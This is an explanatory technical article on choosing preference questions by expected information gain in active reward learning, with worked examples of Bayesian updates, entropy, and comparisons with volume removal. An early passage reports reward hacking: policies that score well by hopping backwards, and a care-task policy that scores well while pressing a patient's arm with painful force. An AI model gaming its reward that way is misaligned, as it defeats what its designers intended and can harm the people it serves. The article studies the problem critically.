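# Choosing preference questions by expected information gain in active reward learning

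## What does a system that learns rewards by asking have to decide?

In active reward learning, an algorithm chooses questions to ask a person in order to learn what they want from a machine. From the answers, it learns a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it meets the person's wishes. The system can then search for behaviour that scores highly, usually through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Much of the work comes from robotics, though researchers now apply the same ideas to language models. Most questions are comparison queries, in which the person sees two (sometimes more) possible behaviours and says which is better.

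*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. The arm should keep the cup upright, stay low over the table, and keep away from the laptop and the person. Few people would dispute these goals, but weighing them against each other is hard. A path that swings wide of the laptop may bring hot coffee closer to the person, so the arm has to learn how much of one goal to give up for another.

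### Why not write the reward by hand?

Engineers often write rewards by hand, and this goes wrong often enough that there is a literature on the problem. Even experienced practitioners mostly design rewards by trial and error, as Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, and they still fall into reward hacking, where a system collects the score without doing what the designer meant. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, attributes the difficulty to encoding several, often competing, objectives in a single number.

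Language models now write reward code, and their rewards often beat human-written ones on benchmark scores, but it is still unclear whether those scores measure the right thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods and also examines the rewards that come with standard test tasks. On the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, two scripted policies earned about as much reward as the best learned ones by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study's human ratings come from only two people, both authors, but the force reading and the hopping do not depend on those ratings.

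Asking people to judge behaviour is attractive because judging is easier than specifying a reward. People find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints through a good motion, and just as hard to say how many points a motion deserves, so *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) had them compare two motions instead. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated figure that learned a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which almost anyone could make even though hardly anyone could write a formula for a backflip. Users also differ in how fast they want a household robot to move and how far they want it to stay from obstacles, as *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out, so no reward written at the factory would suit everyone.

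### The reward as a weighted sum

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions: where the arm is, and how it moves, at each moment from pick-up to put-down. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. In the coffee scene four features matter: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Merker and colleagues measure each one at every state and add up the values along the path, which reduces a whole trajectory to a short list of numbers, φ. The reward function gives each number a weight and adds the results:

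R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

A positive weight on distance to the person means the user wants the cup kept away from people. A negative weight on height means the user wants the cup kept low. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, whose true weights are zero, and the system has to learn this too.

Shi and Knox argue that a weighted sum, though it looks crude, keeps the computation feasible, is readable by people, and allows any curve or threshold inside a feature. For instance, a feature could count the moments when the cup is within 20 centimetres of the laptop. Reward code written by language models mostly takes the same form, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients. However, the weights can express only what the features measure.

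Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change how the trajectories rank. Shi and Knox therefore treat only the direction of w as unknown, which leaves three numbers to learn when there are four features. Merker and colleagues cap the length of w at 1, for a reason related to the person's mistakes.

### How reliably do people choose?

A person who compares two trajectories will sometimes pick the worse one, through haste or because the two are nearly as good as each other. The system needs a choice model, that is, an assumed probability of each answer given a reward function. The usual one for two options A and B is

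P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

How likely the person is to pick one option over the other depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person picks at random, and as the gap widens, the person becomes almost certain to pick the better option.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Trajectory A scores 6 on distance to the person and 2 on distance to the laptop, while trajectory B scores 2 and 6. Height and tilt are the same for both, so those terms cancel. The system is considering only two reward functions, one for a user who cares more about people and one for a user who cares more about the laptop.

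| Reward function | Weight on distance to person | Weight on distance to laptop | R(A) | R(B) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People first | 0.80 | 0.25 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Laptop first | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

People differ in how carefully they answer, and a rationality parameter β, which multiplies every reward in the formula, allows for this:

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

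At β = 0, the user answers at random, whatever the rewards. For the people-first user in the table, β = 0.5 gives a 75% chance of picking A, β = 1 gives 90%, and β = 2 gives nearly 99%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that most methods fix one value of β for all answers. The plain formula is equivalent to setting β = 1.

Doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling all the weights, because the formula contains only their product. A system that sees only choices therefore cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states formally that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the reward is already known. The cap on w is needed because the weights could otherwise grow without limit, which would have the same effect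 on the probabilities as assuming a more reliable person.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reason for using exponentials rather than some other rising curve. Suppose we know only that a person's choices reach some satisfactory level of reward on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the exponential pattern is the most random of them, so it adds no further assumption about how the person decides. This supports using the formula as a default, but it isn't evidence that people behave that way.

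### What one answer changes

The system starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each reward function before any answers. Suppose both rows of the table start at 0.5 and the person picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of that answer under the reward function, then rescales the results to sum to one. For people first, the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for laptop first it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.9 and 0.1. These new probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question.

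Suppose that the next question separates the two hypotheses equally well. If the person again gives the people-first answer, that hypothesis rises to about 0.988. If the person gives the laptop-first answer, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the system is back at 0.5 each. No answer ever strikes a hypothesis out for good, so a slip early on is recoverable. (The calculation assumes that each answer depends only on the reward function and the question. A person who repeats a mistake out of habit breaks that assumption.)

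In practice, weights are continuous, so the system cannot list every hypothesis and update each one. Bıyık and colleagues apply the same rule to a set of sampled weight vectors, which concentr、ate around the plausible values as answers come in.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains. For a list of probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the first answer above removed 0.53 bits. The second answer, if it agrees, removes another 0.37. If it disagrees, entropy goes back up to a full bit, which is why methods for selecting questions work with the average drop over the possible answers.

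That average can never exceed one bit for a comparison of two trajectories. The answer has only two possible values, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, and the expected information it gives about the reward cannot exceed that entropy. A single answer can give more than one bit. If there are eight equally likely reward functions and only one predicts A, hearing A identifies the reward function and removes 3 bits of uncertainty. But that happens only one time in eight, and the average over both answers is 0.54 bits. A question gives a full bit on average only if the system considers both answers equally likely and the person never errs. In the earlier example, both answers are equally likely, but the one-in-ten chance of a wrong pick reduces the expected information by almost half.

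Ten comparisons can therefore carry at most ten bits, enough to single out one reward function among 1,024 equally likely ones if every question were perfect. The questions will not be perfect, and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) adds that the gain per question tends to shrink as learning proceeds, since the system can predict more of the answers. When the reward models are large neural networks, learning can take thousands of comparisons, which Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, regard as often too many to ask of a person.

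### The loop, and the alternative of asking at random

The system begins with a prior over the weights. It chooses a question, shows the trajectories, records the answer, updates the posterior by Bayes' rule, and uses the new posterior to choose the next question. Planning the whole series of questions in advance would be better in principle, but Bıyık and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves large cases in reasonable time. They instead use a greedy procedure, which picks the best single question at each turn without considering later ones.

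Random labelling changes only how the system picks questions. It draws a pair of trajectories at random from a pool, shows it to the person, and updates as before. Picking a pair this way requires no computation, and because no question depends on an earlier answer, a hundred people can work through the pool at once. But the system can draw questions that teach it nothing. Suppose the pair contains a trajectory C that stays 4 units further than the other trajectory from both the person and the laptop. Both reward functions in the table give C the same advantage, 4.2, so under both the probability that the person will choose C is 0.985. When the person chooses C, the posterior doesn't change, even though the question took as much of their time as any other.

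In early work on a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that a system that selected its questions learned the desired reward function faster than systems that did not. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also reports faster learning from selected questions in simulation. With noisier answers, its system needed more questions, but the relative advantage of selecting them grew. In both studies, the researchers already had the true reward function to check against. The same goal of learning from fewer questions now motivates work on language models, where human labels are expensive and, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) puts it, not all pairs of responses are equally important.

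### Three choices that the loop leaves open

A system that learns rewards by asking can use Bayes' rule to learn from each answer, but it also has to decide which question to ask. Merker and colleagues draw their questions from about 30,000 simulated trajectories, which make about 450 million possible pairs to compare. The method covered in this report ranks candidate pairs by expected information gain, which is the average amount an answer would reduce entropy about the reward function.

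The system also has to decide what form the question takes. A query can show four trajectories, which raises the most information an answer can give to two bits but gives the person more to watch. Bıyık and colleagues add a third reply, "About Equal", for people who cannot see a difference. Merker and colleagues add a sentence before the query to tell the person which feature to attend to, such as distance to the person. The system could instead ask the user for a demonstration, given by guiding the arm.

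The system must also decide when to stop asking. As long as people make mistakes, the posterior never becomes certain, so the loop has no natural end, and researchers have used different stopping rules. Merker and colleagues asked participants in their user study ten questions per task. Zhou and Biyik set a budget in advance. Shi and Knox, whose method assumes consistent answers, stop when the remaining range of weights is narrower than a chosen tolerance. Bıyık and colleagues give every question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question is worth its penalty.

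## How is the expected information from a question calculated?

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed scoring experiments by their expected information in 1956, long before anyone scored questions about robot behaviour this way. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, name his paper as one of the first proposals of the method. Other fields later used it under names such as entropy testing, the splitting algorithm and information pursuit. In 1992 David MacKay applied it to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label.

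In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) applied the measure to preferences. Their method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), significantly outperformed random selection in classification and on three datasets they had converted into preference tasks. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed using the measure to learn robot rewards. They intended it to replace volume removal, an earlier criterion that picks the question likely to discard the most probability mass over reward functions.

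### Two forms of the same quantity

Let w stand for the weights of the reward function and a for the person's answer to a particular question. The expected information gain of that question is

I = H(w) − E[H(w | a)]

H(w) is the entropy of the current posterior. H(w | a) is the entropy after the answer a, and E averages over the possible answers, weighting each by the probability the system assigns it. The formula gives the average drop in entropy, as defined in the previous section.

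The same number can come from the answers instead of the weights. Written out in full, the average drop in entropy is an average of log ratios:

I = Σ P(w, a) log₂ [P(w | a) / P(w)]

where the sum runs over all reward functions and all answers. By Bayes' rule, P(w | a) = P(a | w) P(w) / P(a), so the ratio in the brackets equals P(a | w) / P(a). Substituting it gives

I = Σ P(w, a) log₂ [P(a | w) / P(a)] = H(a) − E[H(a | w)]

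Here E averages over reward functions. H(a) is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. E[H(a | w)] is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known, and it comes entirely from randomness in the person's choices. The quantity I is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. It is symmetric, so the answer gives as much information about the person's preferences as the preferences would give about the answer (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017, *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*).

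The two forms are equal, but the first is much harder to compute. It requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, and the entropy of each posterior, which is a continuous distribution with one dimension per feature. Bıyık and colleagues searched a pool of 500,000 candidate comparisons, so the first form would have required computing a million posteriors before each question. The second form requires only the current posterior. Its entropies are all entropies of the answer, which has two possible values, and the choice model gives P(a | w) directly.

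### Three questions compared

The table uses the two equally likely reward functions from the coffee example, one for a user who puts people first and one for a user who puts the laptop first. It gives invented answer probabilities for three questions and the information gain calculated from them.

| Question | P(A), people first | P(A), laptop first | H(a) | Average entropy of the answer once w is known | Expected gain in bits |
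|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trade-off | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Nearly identical paths | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| A is better for both users | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

In the clear trade-off, one path stays further from the person and the other stays further from the laptop. The nearly identical paths differ in the same way but only slightly, so the reward gap is 0.2 instead of 2.2 and either user would choose almost at random. The question in the last row is useless in the same way as the one with trajectory C in the previous section. The trade-off question provides about 73 times as much expected information as the near-tie, though each requires one answer.

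The first form gives the same results. The trade-off question lowers the entropy by 0.53 bits, the same as the first answer in the previous section. The near-tie question moves the posterior only to 0.55 and 0.45, which still has an entropy of 0.993 bits.

A system that looked only at H(a), a rule called uncertainty sampling, would rate the first two questions as equally good because it can't predict the answer to either. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, tested this rule on simulated people choosing between pairs of lotteries, to find out which of four economic theories described each person. The answers were drawn from the same exponential choice model. Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than picking questions at random, while information gain did better than random. So the subtracted term matters a great deal when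 answers are noisy. It also affects how easy the questions are for people, as the next section explains.

### Estimating the gain from samples

With continuous weights, the averages over w are integrals that nobody can solve exactly in most cases. Bıyık and colleagues approximate them with M weight vectors sampled from the posterior. For each candidate question, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each sampled weight vector, compute the probability of each answer from the choice model.
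2. Average these probabilities over the M samples, which gives the system's prediction of the answer.
3. Compute the entropy of that averaged prediction. This estimates H(a).
4. Compute the entropy of the answer separately for each sample, and average the M results. This estimates E[H(a | w)].
5. Subtract the second entropy from the first.

Suppose there are four samples, and under them the probability of choosing A is 0.95, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.525, which has an entropy of 0.998 bits. The four separate entropies are 0.286, 0.610, 0.722 and 0.469, with an average of 0.522. The estimated gain is 0.476 bits. In one formula, the estimate is

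I ≈ (1/M) Σ P(a | w) log₂ [P(a | w) / P̄(a)]

where the sum runs over both answers and all M samples, and P̄(a) is the averaged prediction from step 2. The system then asks the candidate with the highest estimate, and it draws new samples after each update. Bıyık and colleagues drew theirs with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which wanders through the space of weights and spends more time where the posterior is high. With 100 samples and 500,000 candidates, one round takes 100 million evaluations of the choice model, which is a lot but consists of very simple arithmetic.

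With few samples, the estimate is too low on average. With only one, the averaged prediction equals that sample's own prediction, the two entropies cancel, and every question scores 0 bits. A handful of samples will usually agree with each other more than the full posterior does, so the system underestimates how uncertain the answer is. This happens because entropy is a concave function (its graph curves downwards), and random error in the averaged probability lowers H(a) on average. Step 4 doesn't have this problem because it is a plain average. For the trade-off question in the table, the average estimate over many independent draws is as follows.

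| Number of samples M | Average estimate in bits (true value 0.531) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.483 |
| 100 | 0.526 |

A similar proportion is missing from the estimate for the near-tie, so the bias alone would not change which of the two questions ranks higher. The bias matters more when the system compares the gain with something measured separately, such as the effort of asking. Scatter in the estimates affects the ranking more. With two samples, there is an even chance that both represent the same kind of user, and then the best question in the table scores zero, the same as the useless one. A search over 500,000 candidates also favours whatever question best separates the particular samples drawn, even if it separates the rest of the posterior poorly. Successive Metropolis–Hastings samples also resemble each other, so 100 of them hold less information than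 100 independent draws. Similar problems arise outside preference learning. *PAC Greedy Maximization with Efficient Bounds* (2016) notes that unbiased estimates of conditional entropy are hard to find, and instead proposes confidence bounds that take little computation.

### Choosing one question at a time

The total information from k answers equals the gain from the first, plus the expected gain from the second once the first is known, and so on. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) explains that the greedy method is called greedy because it maximises only the next term in this sum. Maximising each term separately typically doesn't maximise the total, as *Nonlinear Bayesian optimal experimental design using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2024) points out, because the best question now may leave less informative questions for later.

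It makes sense to accept this because choosing ten questions together would take far more computation. A pool of 500,000 comparisons contains roughly 10⁵⁰ different sets of ten, and scoring each set requires considering 1,024 possible patterns of answers. The greedy method makes 500,000 estimates per question, or five million for ten questions, and each estimate involves only two possible answers.

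### The guarantee from diminishing returns

Bıyık and colleagues use submodularity to argue that greedy selection can't fall arbitrarily far behind the best set of questions. Golovin and Krause (2011) informally describe submodularity as diminishing returns, meaning that adding an element to a small set helps more than adding the same element to a larger set that contains the small one. In reward learning, the elements are questions, and the value of a set is the information that the answers give about w.

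Information about w has diminishing returns as long as each answer depends only on the reward function and the question. In that case, the information from a set of questions is the joint entropy of all the answers minus the sum of the entropies that come from the person's randomness on each question. The joint entropy has diminishing returns because each further answer is easier to predict when more of the others are known. Subtracting the sum doesn't change this, because each question adds a fixed amount to it.

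The guarantee follows from diminishing returns. The best possible set of ten questions would give some total amount of information. At any point, adding those ten to the questions already asked would close the remaining gap to that total, so at least one of them must close at least a tenth of the gap by itself. The greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Each question therefore shrinks the gap to at most 0.9 of its previous size. After ten questions, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the gap remains, and the greedy method has collected at least 65% of the best total. For larger sets, the figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, a result that George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher published in 1978.

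According to Bıyık and colleagues, greedy selection gains at least 1 − ε times as much information as the optimal sequence if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, the system may need 23 questions to guarantee 90% of the information that the best ten could give. Greedy selection usually does much better than this in practice, and *On Greedy Maximization of Entropy* (Sharma et al., 2015) gives a theoretical explanation for problems with a certain Gaussian structure, such as placing sensors.

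The theorem's two stated assumptions are that the questions come from a finite set and that sampling introduces no error. A fixed pool of 500,000 comparisons meets the first assumption, but the second never holds exactly, for the reasons just given.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A more serious gap between the theorem and the method is that the proof assumes a fixed set of questions and averages their value over all the answers the person might give. The method instead chooses each question after receiving the previous answers, and diminishing returns may not hold once those answers are known.

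In the coffee example, suppose the posterior is 0.9 for people first and 0.1 for laptop first. The trade-off question then has an expected gain of 0.211 bits. With probability 0.82, the system gets the people-first answer, and a second, equally reliable trade-off question would be worth only 0.030 bits. With probability 0.18, it gets the other answer, which returns the posterior to 0.5 each and raises the value of the second question to 0.531 bits, more than twice the value of the first. Averaged over both cases, the value still falls to 0.120 bits, as submodularity requires.

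*Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* studies linear measurements with Gaussian noise, where the information gain depends on which measurement is chosen but not on its result. A planner can therefore fix the whole series of measurements in advance without losing any information. With comparison queries, the gain also depends on the answers, and being able to react to them is much of the reason for choosing questions one at a time.

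Part of the guarantee still holds for an adaptive greedy system, which collects at least 63% of the information in the best fixed list. Whatever the answers so far, the questions on that list still have diminishing returns under the new posterior. On average, they can also supply at least the list's total information minus what the system has already learned, so the step-by-step argument above still works. The argument doesn't show how close the system comes to the best adaptive strategy, which plans ahead for every possible answer.

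For that comparison, Golovin and Krause introduced a stronger property in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), which requires that a question's expected benefit never rise, whatever answers have come in. The surprising answer in the coffee example violates this requirement, so expected information gain with noisy answers does not have the property in general.

### What Golovin, Krause and Ray prove

Golovin and colleagues report that, without noise, when every reward function predicts every answer with certainty, greedy information gain is equivalent to generalized binary search, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability mass. On average, this search needs at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. Finding a strategy with a substantially better factor is NP-hard. With 1,024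 equally likely reward functions, the factor is 7.9, although the greedy method needs only ten questions if each can halve the remaining candidates. With continuous weights, p shrinks towards zero as the hypotheses become finer, so the bound grows indefinitely and becomes uninformative.

The expected information from a question depends on the kind of noise in people's answers. If people made independent errors each time, the system could repeat a question and take the majority answer. Golovin and Krause distinguish this from persistent noise, where repeating the question produces the same answer. People who misread a question or stick to their first answer are closer to the persistent case.

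Golovin and colleagues treat each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors as a separate case, and group the cases that share a hypothesis into a class, which the system needs to identify. They construct a problem in which greedy information gain about the class performs very badly. In a preference version of this problem, 1,024 reward functions are equally likely, and there is an even chance that the person has mixed up the two answer buttons. One check question reveals whether the buttons are swapped. Ten comparisons each split the reward functions in half, but a swap reverses every answer to them. Another 1,024 slow questions each test a single reward function, and a swap does not affect them.

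A sensible strategy asks the check question and then the ten comparisons, 11 questions in all. The greedy system asks none of these, because none gives any information about the reward function by itself. The answer to a comparison could be read either way until the check question is answered. The greedy system instead asks a slow question, which gives about 0.011 bits and usually rules out only one reward function, and then faces the same choice again. It needs about 512 questions on average. As the number of hypotheses n grows, the ratio of its question count to the sensible strategy's grows in proportion to n/log n.

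The failure occurs because the questions are worthless separately but valuable together, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The guarantee of Bıyık and colleagues requires that answers depend only on the reward function and the question, but the swapped buttons affect all the answers at once. The standard choice model excludes such a factor, though one may affect real users' answers. An unknown rationality parameter β has a similar effect. A calibration question with a known best answer gives no information about w, but it makes every later answer easier to interpret.

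In this example, the system could avoid the trap by measuring information about the reward function and the buttons together, since the check question and each comparison would then score a full bit. This doesn't work for every problem. Golovin and colleagues describe one in which the system only has to find out whether one particular hypothesis out of n is true, which takes a single question. A method that tries to identify the full hypothesis scores n questions as equally good, and may need n/2 of them on average before it finds the answer.

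The EC² algorithm draws a line between every two cases that belong to different classes and weights it by the product of the two cases' probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out either end, and EC² picks the question expected to cut the most weight. This objective has the adaptive property that information gain lacks, so EC² has the same kind of logarithmic guarantee as in the noise-free problem. The drawback is that EC² needs a list of every possible pattern of errors, which can be exponentially long.

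### When greedy selection is close to the best

The bad cases for greedy selection depend on an awkward set of available questions, and later work has looked for conditions that exclude them. Pallone and colleagues show that greedy selection is optimal for reducing entropy if the system can construct any options it likes and the chance of error depends only on which option the person truly prefers. For example, with two options per question and a fixed 10% error rate, no question can give more than 0.531 bits. The system can reach this limit every time, whatever the earlier answers were, by constructing a question that splits the posterior in half, so planning ahead can't do better.

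Most systems choose from a limited pool of questions, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume only that at every stage some yes-or-no question has a probability of "yes" within δ of one half. If the answers contain no errors, the greedy method needs on average at most H / h(½ + δ) questions, where H is the starting entropy and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. No strategy can average fewer than H questions. Even at δ = 0.4, where the best available question may have a 90% chance of one answer, the greedy method needs at most about twice the minimum.

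This was checked on a guessing game with 200 bird species and 312 questions about features such as wing colour and beak shape. In this game, δ was 0.22 and the starting entropy was 7.64 bits. The greedy method needed 7.70 questions on average, below the bound of 8.93. An older bound that makes no assumption about the questions gave 161.86, which shows how poorly a worst-case bound predicts performance on ordinary problems.

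For answers that are wrong with a fixed probability α, the bound becomes H / (h(½ + δ) − h(α)). With 10 bits to learn, δ = 0.1 and one answer in ten wrong, the bound is about 20 questions. It applies to any level of confidence the system can reach despite the noise, which in this case is at most about 94%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that δ isn't known beforehand and that real errors are often not independent of what the system is trying to learn. For persistent noise, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) prove in *Sequential Information Maximization* that greedy selection is nearly optimal if the noise leaves the possible outcomes sufficiently distinct. They also give examples in which greedy selection fails to pick informative tests because the outcomes are not distinct enough.

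The exponential choice model doesn't satisfy the conditions of Pallone and colleagues or of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, because its error rate depends on the gap between the two rewards, and so on the weights the system is trying to learn. For comparisons of trajectories, the firm result is therefore the one that compares greedy selection with the best fixed list of questions, and any further support for greedy selection comes from experiments. The lottery simulations of Golovin and colleagues used exponential choice probabilities and included a fast approximation of EC², which significantly outperformed information gain when the parameters of the economic theories were fixed. When those parameters were also uncertain, which is closer to the situation of a system learning a reward function, information gain did marginally better.

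## Does choosing by information gain give people easier questions?

A question that someone can't answer reliably wastes their time and may lead to a wrong answer being used to update the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that volume removal, then a popular way to select comparisons, tends to pick such questions, and that choosing by information gain avoids them without a separate term for how easy a question is.

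They give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, where the right speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal favours questions that split this range in half, so it may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two motions apart. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range at the same point, and most people would know which they preferred.

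### How volume removal scores a question

Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal for reward learning in 2017. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding probability of the answer. Before the system rescales these products, they add up to less than one, and the difference from one is the volume removed. In the first coffee example, the products were 0.45 and 0.05, so the answer removed a volume of 0.5.

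The score of a question is the average of 1 − P(a | w) over the possible answers and the current posterior. Averaging P(a | w) over the posterior gives P(a), so the score simplifies to

V = Σ P(a) (1 − P(a)) = 1 − Σ P(a)²

where the sums run over the answers.

This works well if people never make mistakes. The rule is then the generalized binary search described in the previous section, and only reward functions that the answer rules out lose mass. With noisy answers, reward functions that predicted the answer correctly also lose mass. A reward function that gave the answer a probability of 0.9 still loses a tenth of its mass, and that loss counts as progress under the formula.

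*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that volume removal also has a guarantee for greedy selection, because its objective is submodular. However, the guarantee is about how much volume is removed, so it is useful only if removing volume means learning something.

### Identical trajectories get the highest score

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question can get the highest possible score while teaching the system nothing. Take a question with K trajectories. The K answer probabilities sum to one, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, in which case it is 1/K. No question can therefore score above 1 − 1/K. Now show the person the same trajectory K times. The choice model gives each copy a probability of 1/K under every reward function, so the question scores exactly 1 − 1/K. (One step of the published proof averages the squares over reward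 functions instead of squaring the average, but the bound holds either way.)

For two identical trajectories, the score is 0.5. Two hypotheses that each start with probability 0.5 both drop to 0.25, which removes half the total. Rescaling returns both to 0.5, so the posterior equals the prior.

Their second example compares two questions. For one, every reward function gives answers A and B equal probability. For the other, half of the reward functions predict A with near certainty, and the other half predict B with near certainty. The table rounds these near-certain probabilities to 1.

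| Question | P(A), one half of the hypotheses | P(A), other half | Volume removed | H(a) | Average entropy of the answer once w is known | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean split | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Volume removal gives the two questions the same score, although one is useless and the other is the best possible comparison. It also gives a score of 0.5 to both the clear trade-off and the nearly identical paths in the coffee questions from the previous section, even though the trade-off carries far more information.

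For any comparison of two trajectories, V equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of A. Both V and H(a) are highest at p = 0.5 and fall steadily on either side. Volume removal therefore ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling, which did worse than random questions in the lottery simulations of Golovin and colleagues.

Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies. According to Bıyık and colleagues, this is because the optimisation is difficult and the search usually gets stuck at a local optimum, which may be more informative than a pair of identical trajectories. A better search algorithm could therefore have produced worse questions. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for active reward learning, also describes the optimisation as ill-posed.

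### Why information gain favours clear choices

The subtracted term in H(a) − E[H(a | w)] measures how unsure the person would be of their own answer. The table shows how this uncertainty falls as the reward gap grows, for β = 1.

| Reward gap | Chance that the person picks the worse option | Entropy of the answer in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.993 |
| 1.0 | 27% | 0.840 |
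| 2.2 | 10% | 0.469 |
| 4.0 | 2% | 0.130 |

A question whose options are nearly tied therefore loses almost all of its score, while one with a large gap between the options keeps most of it. The term is an average over the posterior, so a question scores well if most plausible users would find it easy, even though they would give different answers.

Choosing by information gain can favor a harder question over an easier one. The coffee question where A is better for both users is easy but has no information gain. The question about nearly identical paths has slightly more, so it ranks higher, although the person would be close to guessing. Ease counts only when it makes an answer more informative. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants easier questions could give the subtracted term more weight, but they leave this for further research.

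The questions also tend to become harder as the system learns. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain this geometrically in *Improving through Interaction*. Their formula calculates H(a) from the single most probable weight vector rather than the whole posterior, so H(a) is high when the options have equal reward under that estimate. The subtracted term favours options whose features are far apart. Early on, the estimate is poor, so options that tie under it can differ greatly under the person's true reward function. Once the estimate is close to the truth, such options nearly tie for the person too, so any question whose answer the system can't predict is also hard for the person.

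### Results with simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks:

- an abstract linear system with six state variables and three controls
- a car driving near another vehicle
- a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets
- a Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and an arm, reaching among obstacles

For each task, they drew 100 reward functions at random and simulated a user for each one. They used random actions to generate the trajectories in the pool of 500,000 pairs. They measured success by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the sampled weights, which is 1 when all the sampled weights point in the same direction as the true weights.

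The system learned faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. This also held in three of the tasks when the system optimised trajectories directly, so the result didn't depend on using a fixed pool of questions. Adding an "About Equal" answer helped volume removal, partly because pairs of identical trajectories then no longer get the top score. Learning still converged faster with information gain, which *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports.

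The simulated users also gave significantly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to questions chosen by volume removal. The reduction was largest in the early questions, which fits the argument that questions get harder as the estimate improves. But information gain reduced wrong answers only slightly compared with random selection. Random pairs were already fairly easy, and volume removal led to more wrong answers because it favored near-ties. The advantage of information gain over random selection must therefore come mostly from how much information the answers provide.

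The simulated users answered according to the same choice model that the system used to select its questions, so by design they made fewer mistakes when the reward gap was larger. The simulations show that choosing by information gain finds questions with larger gaps, but only a study with people can show whether those questions feel easier.

### The 2019 user study

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. To keep their preferences consistent, participants first ranked the features, which were described in plain language. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each method, without knowing which method chose each one.

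After every question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. Questions chosen by information gain received higher ratings in all three tasks (p < 0.005). The researchers used a test for independent samples even though the same people had rated both methods, so the agreement across tasks is better evidence than the exact p-value.

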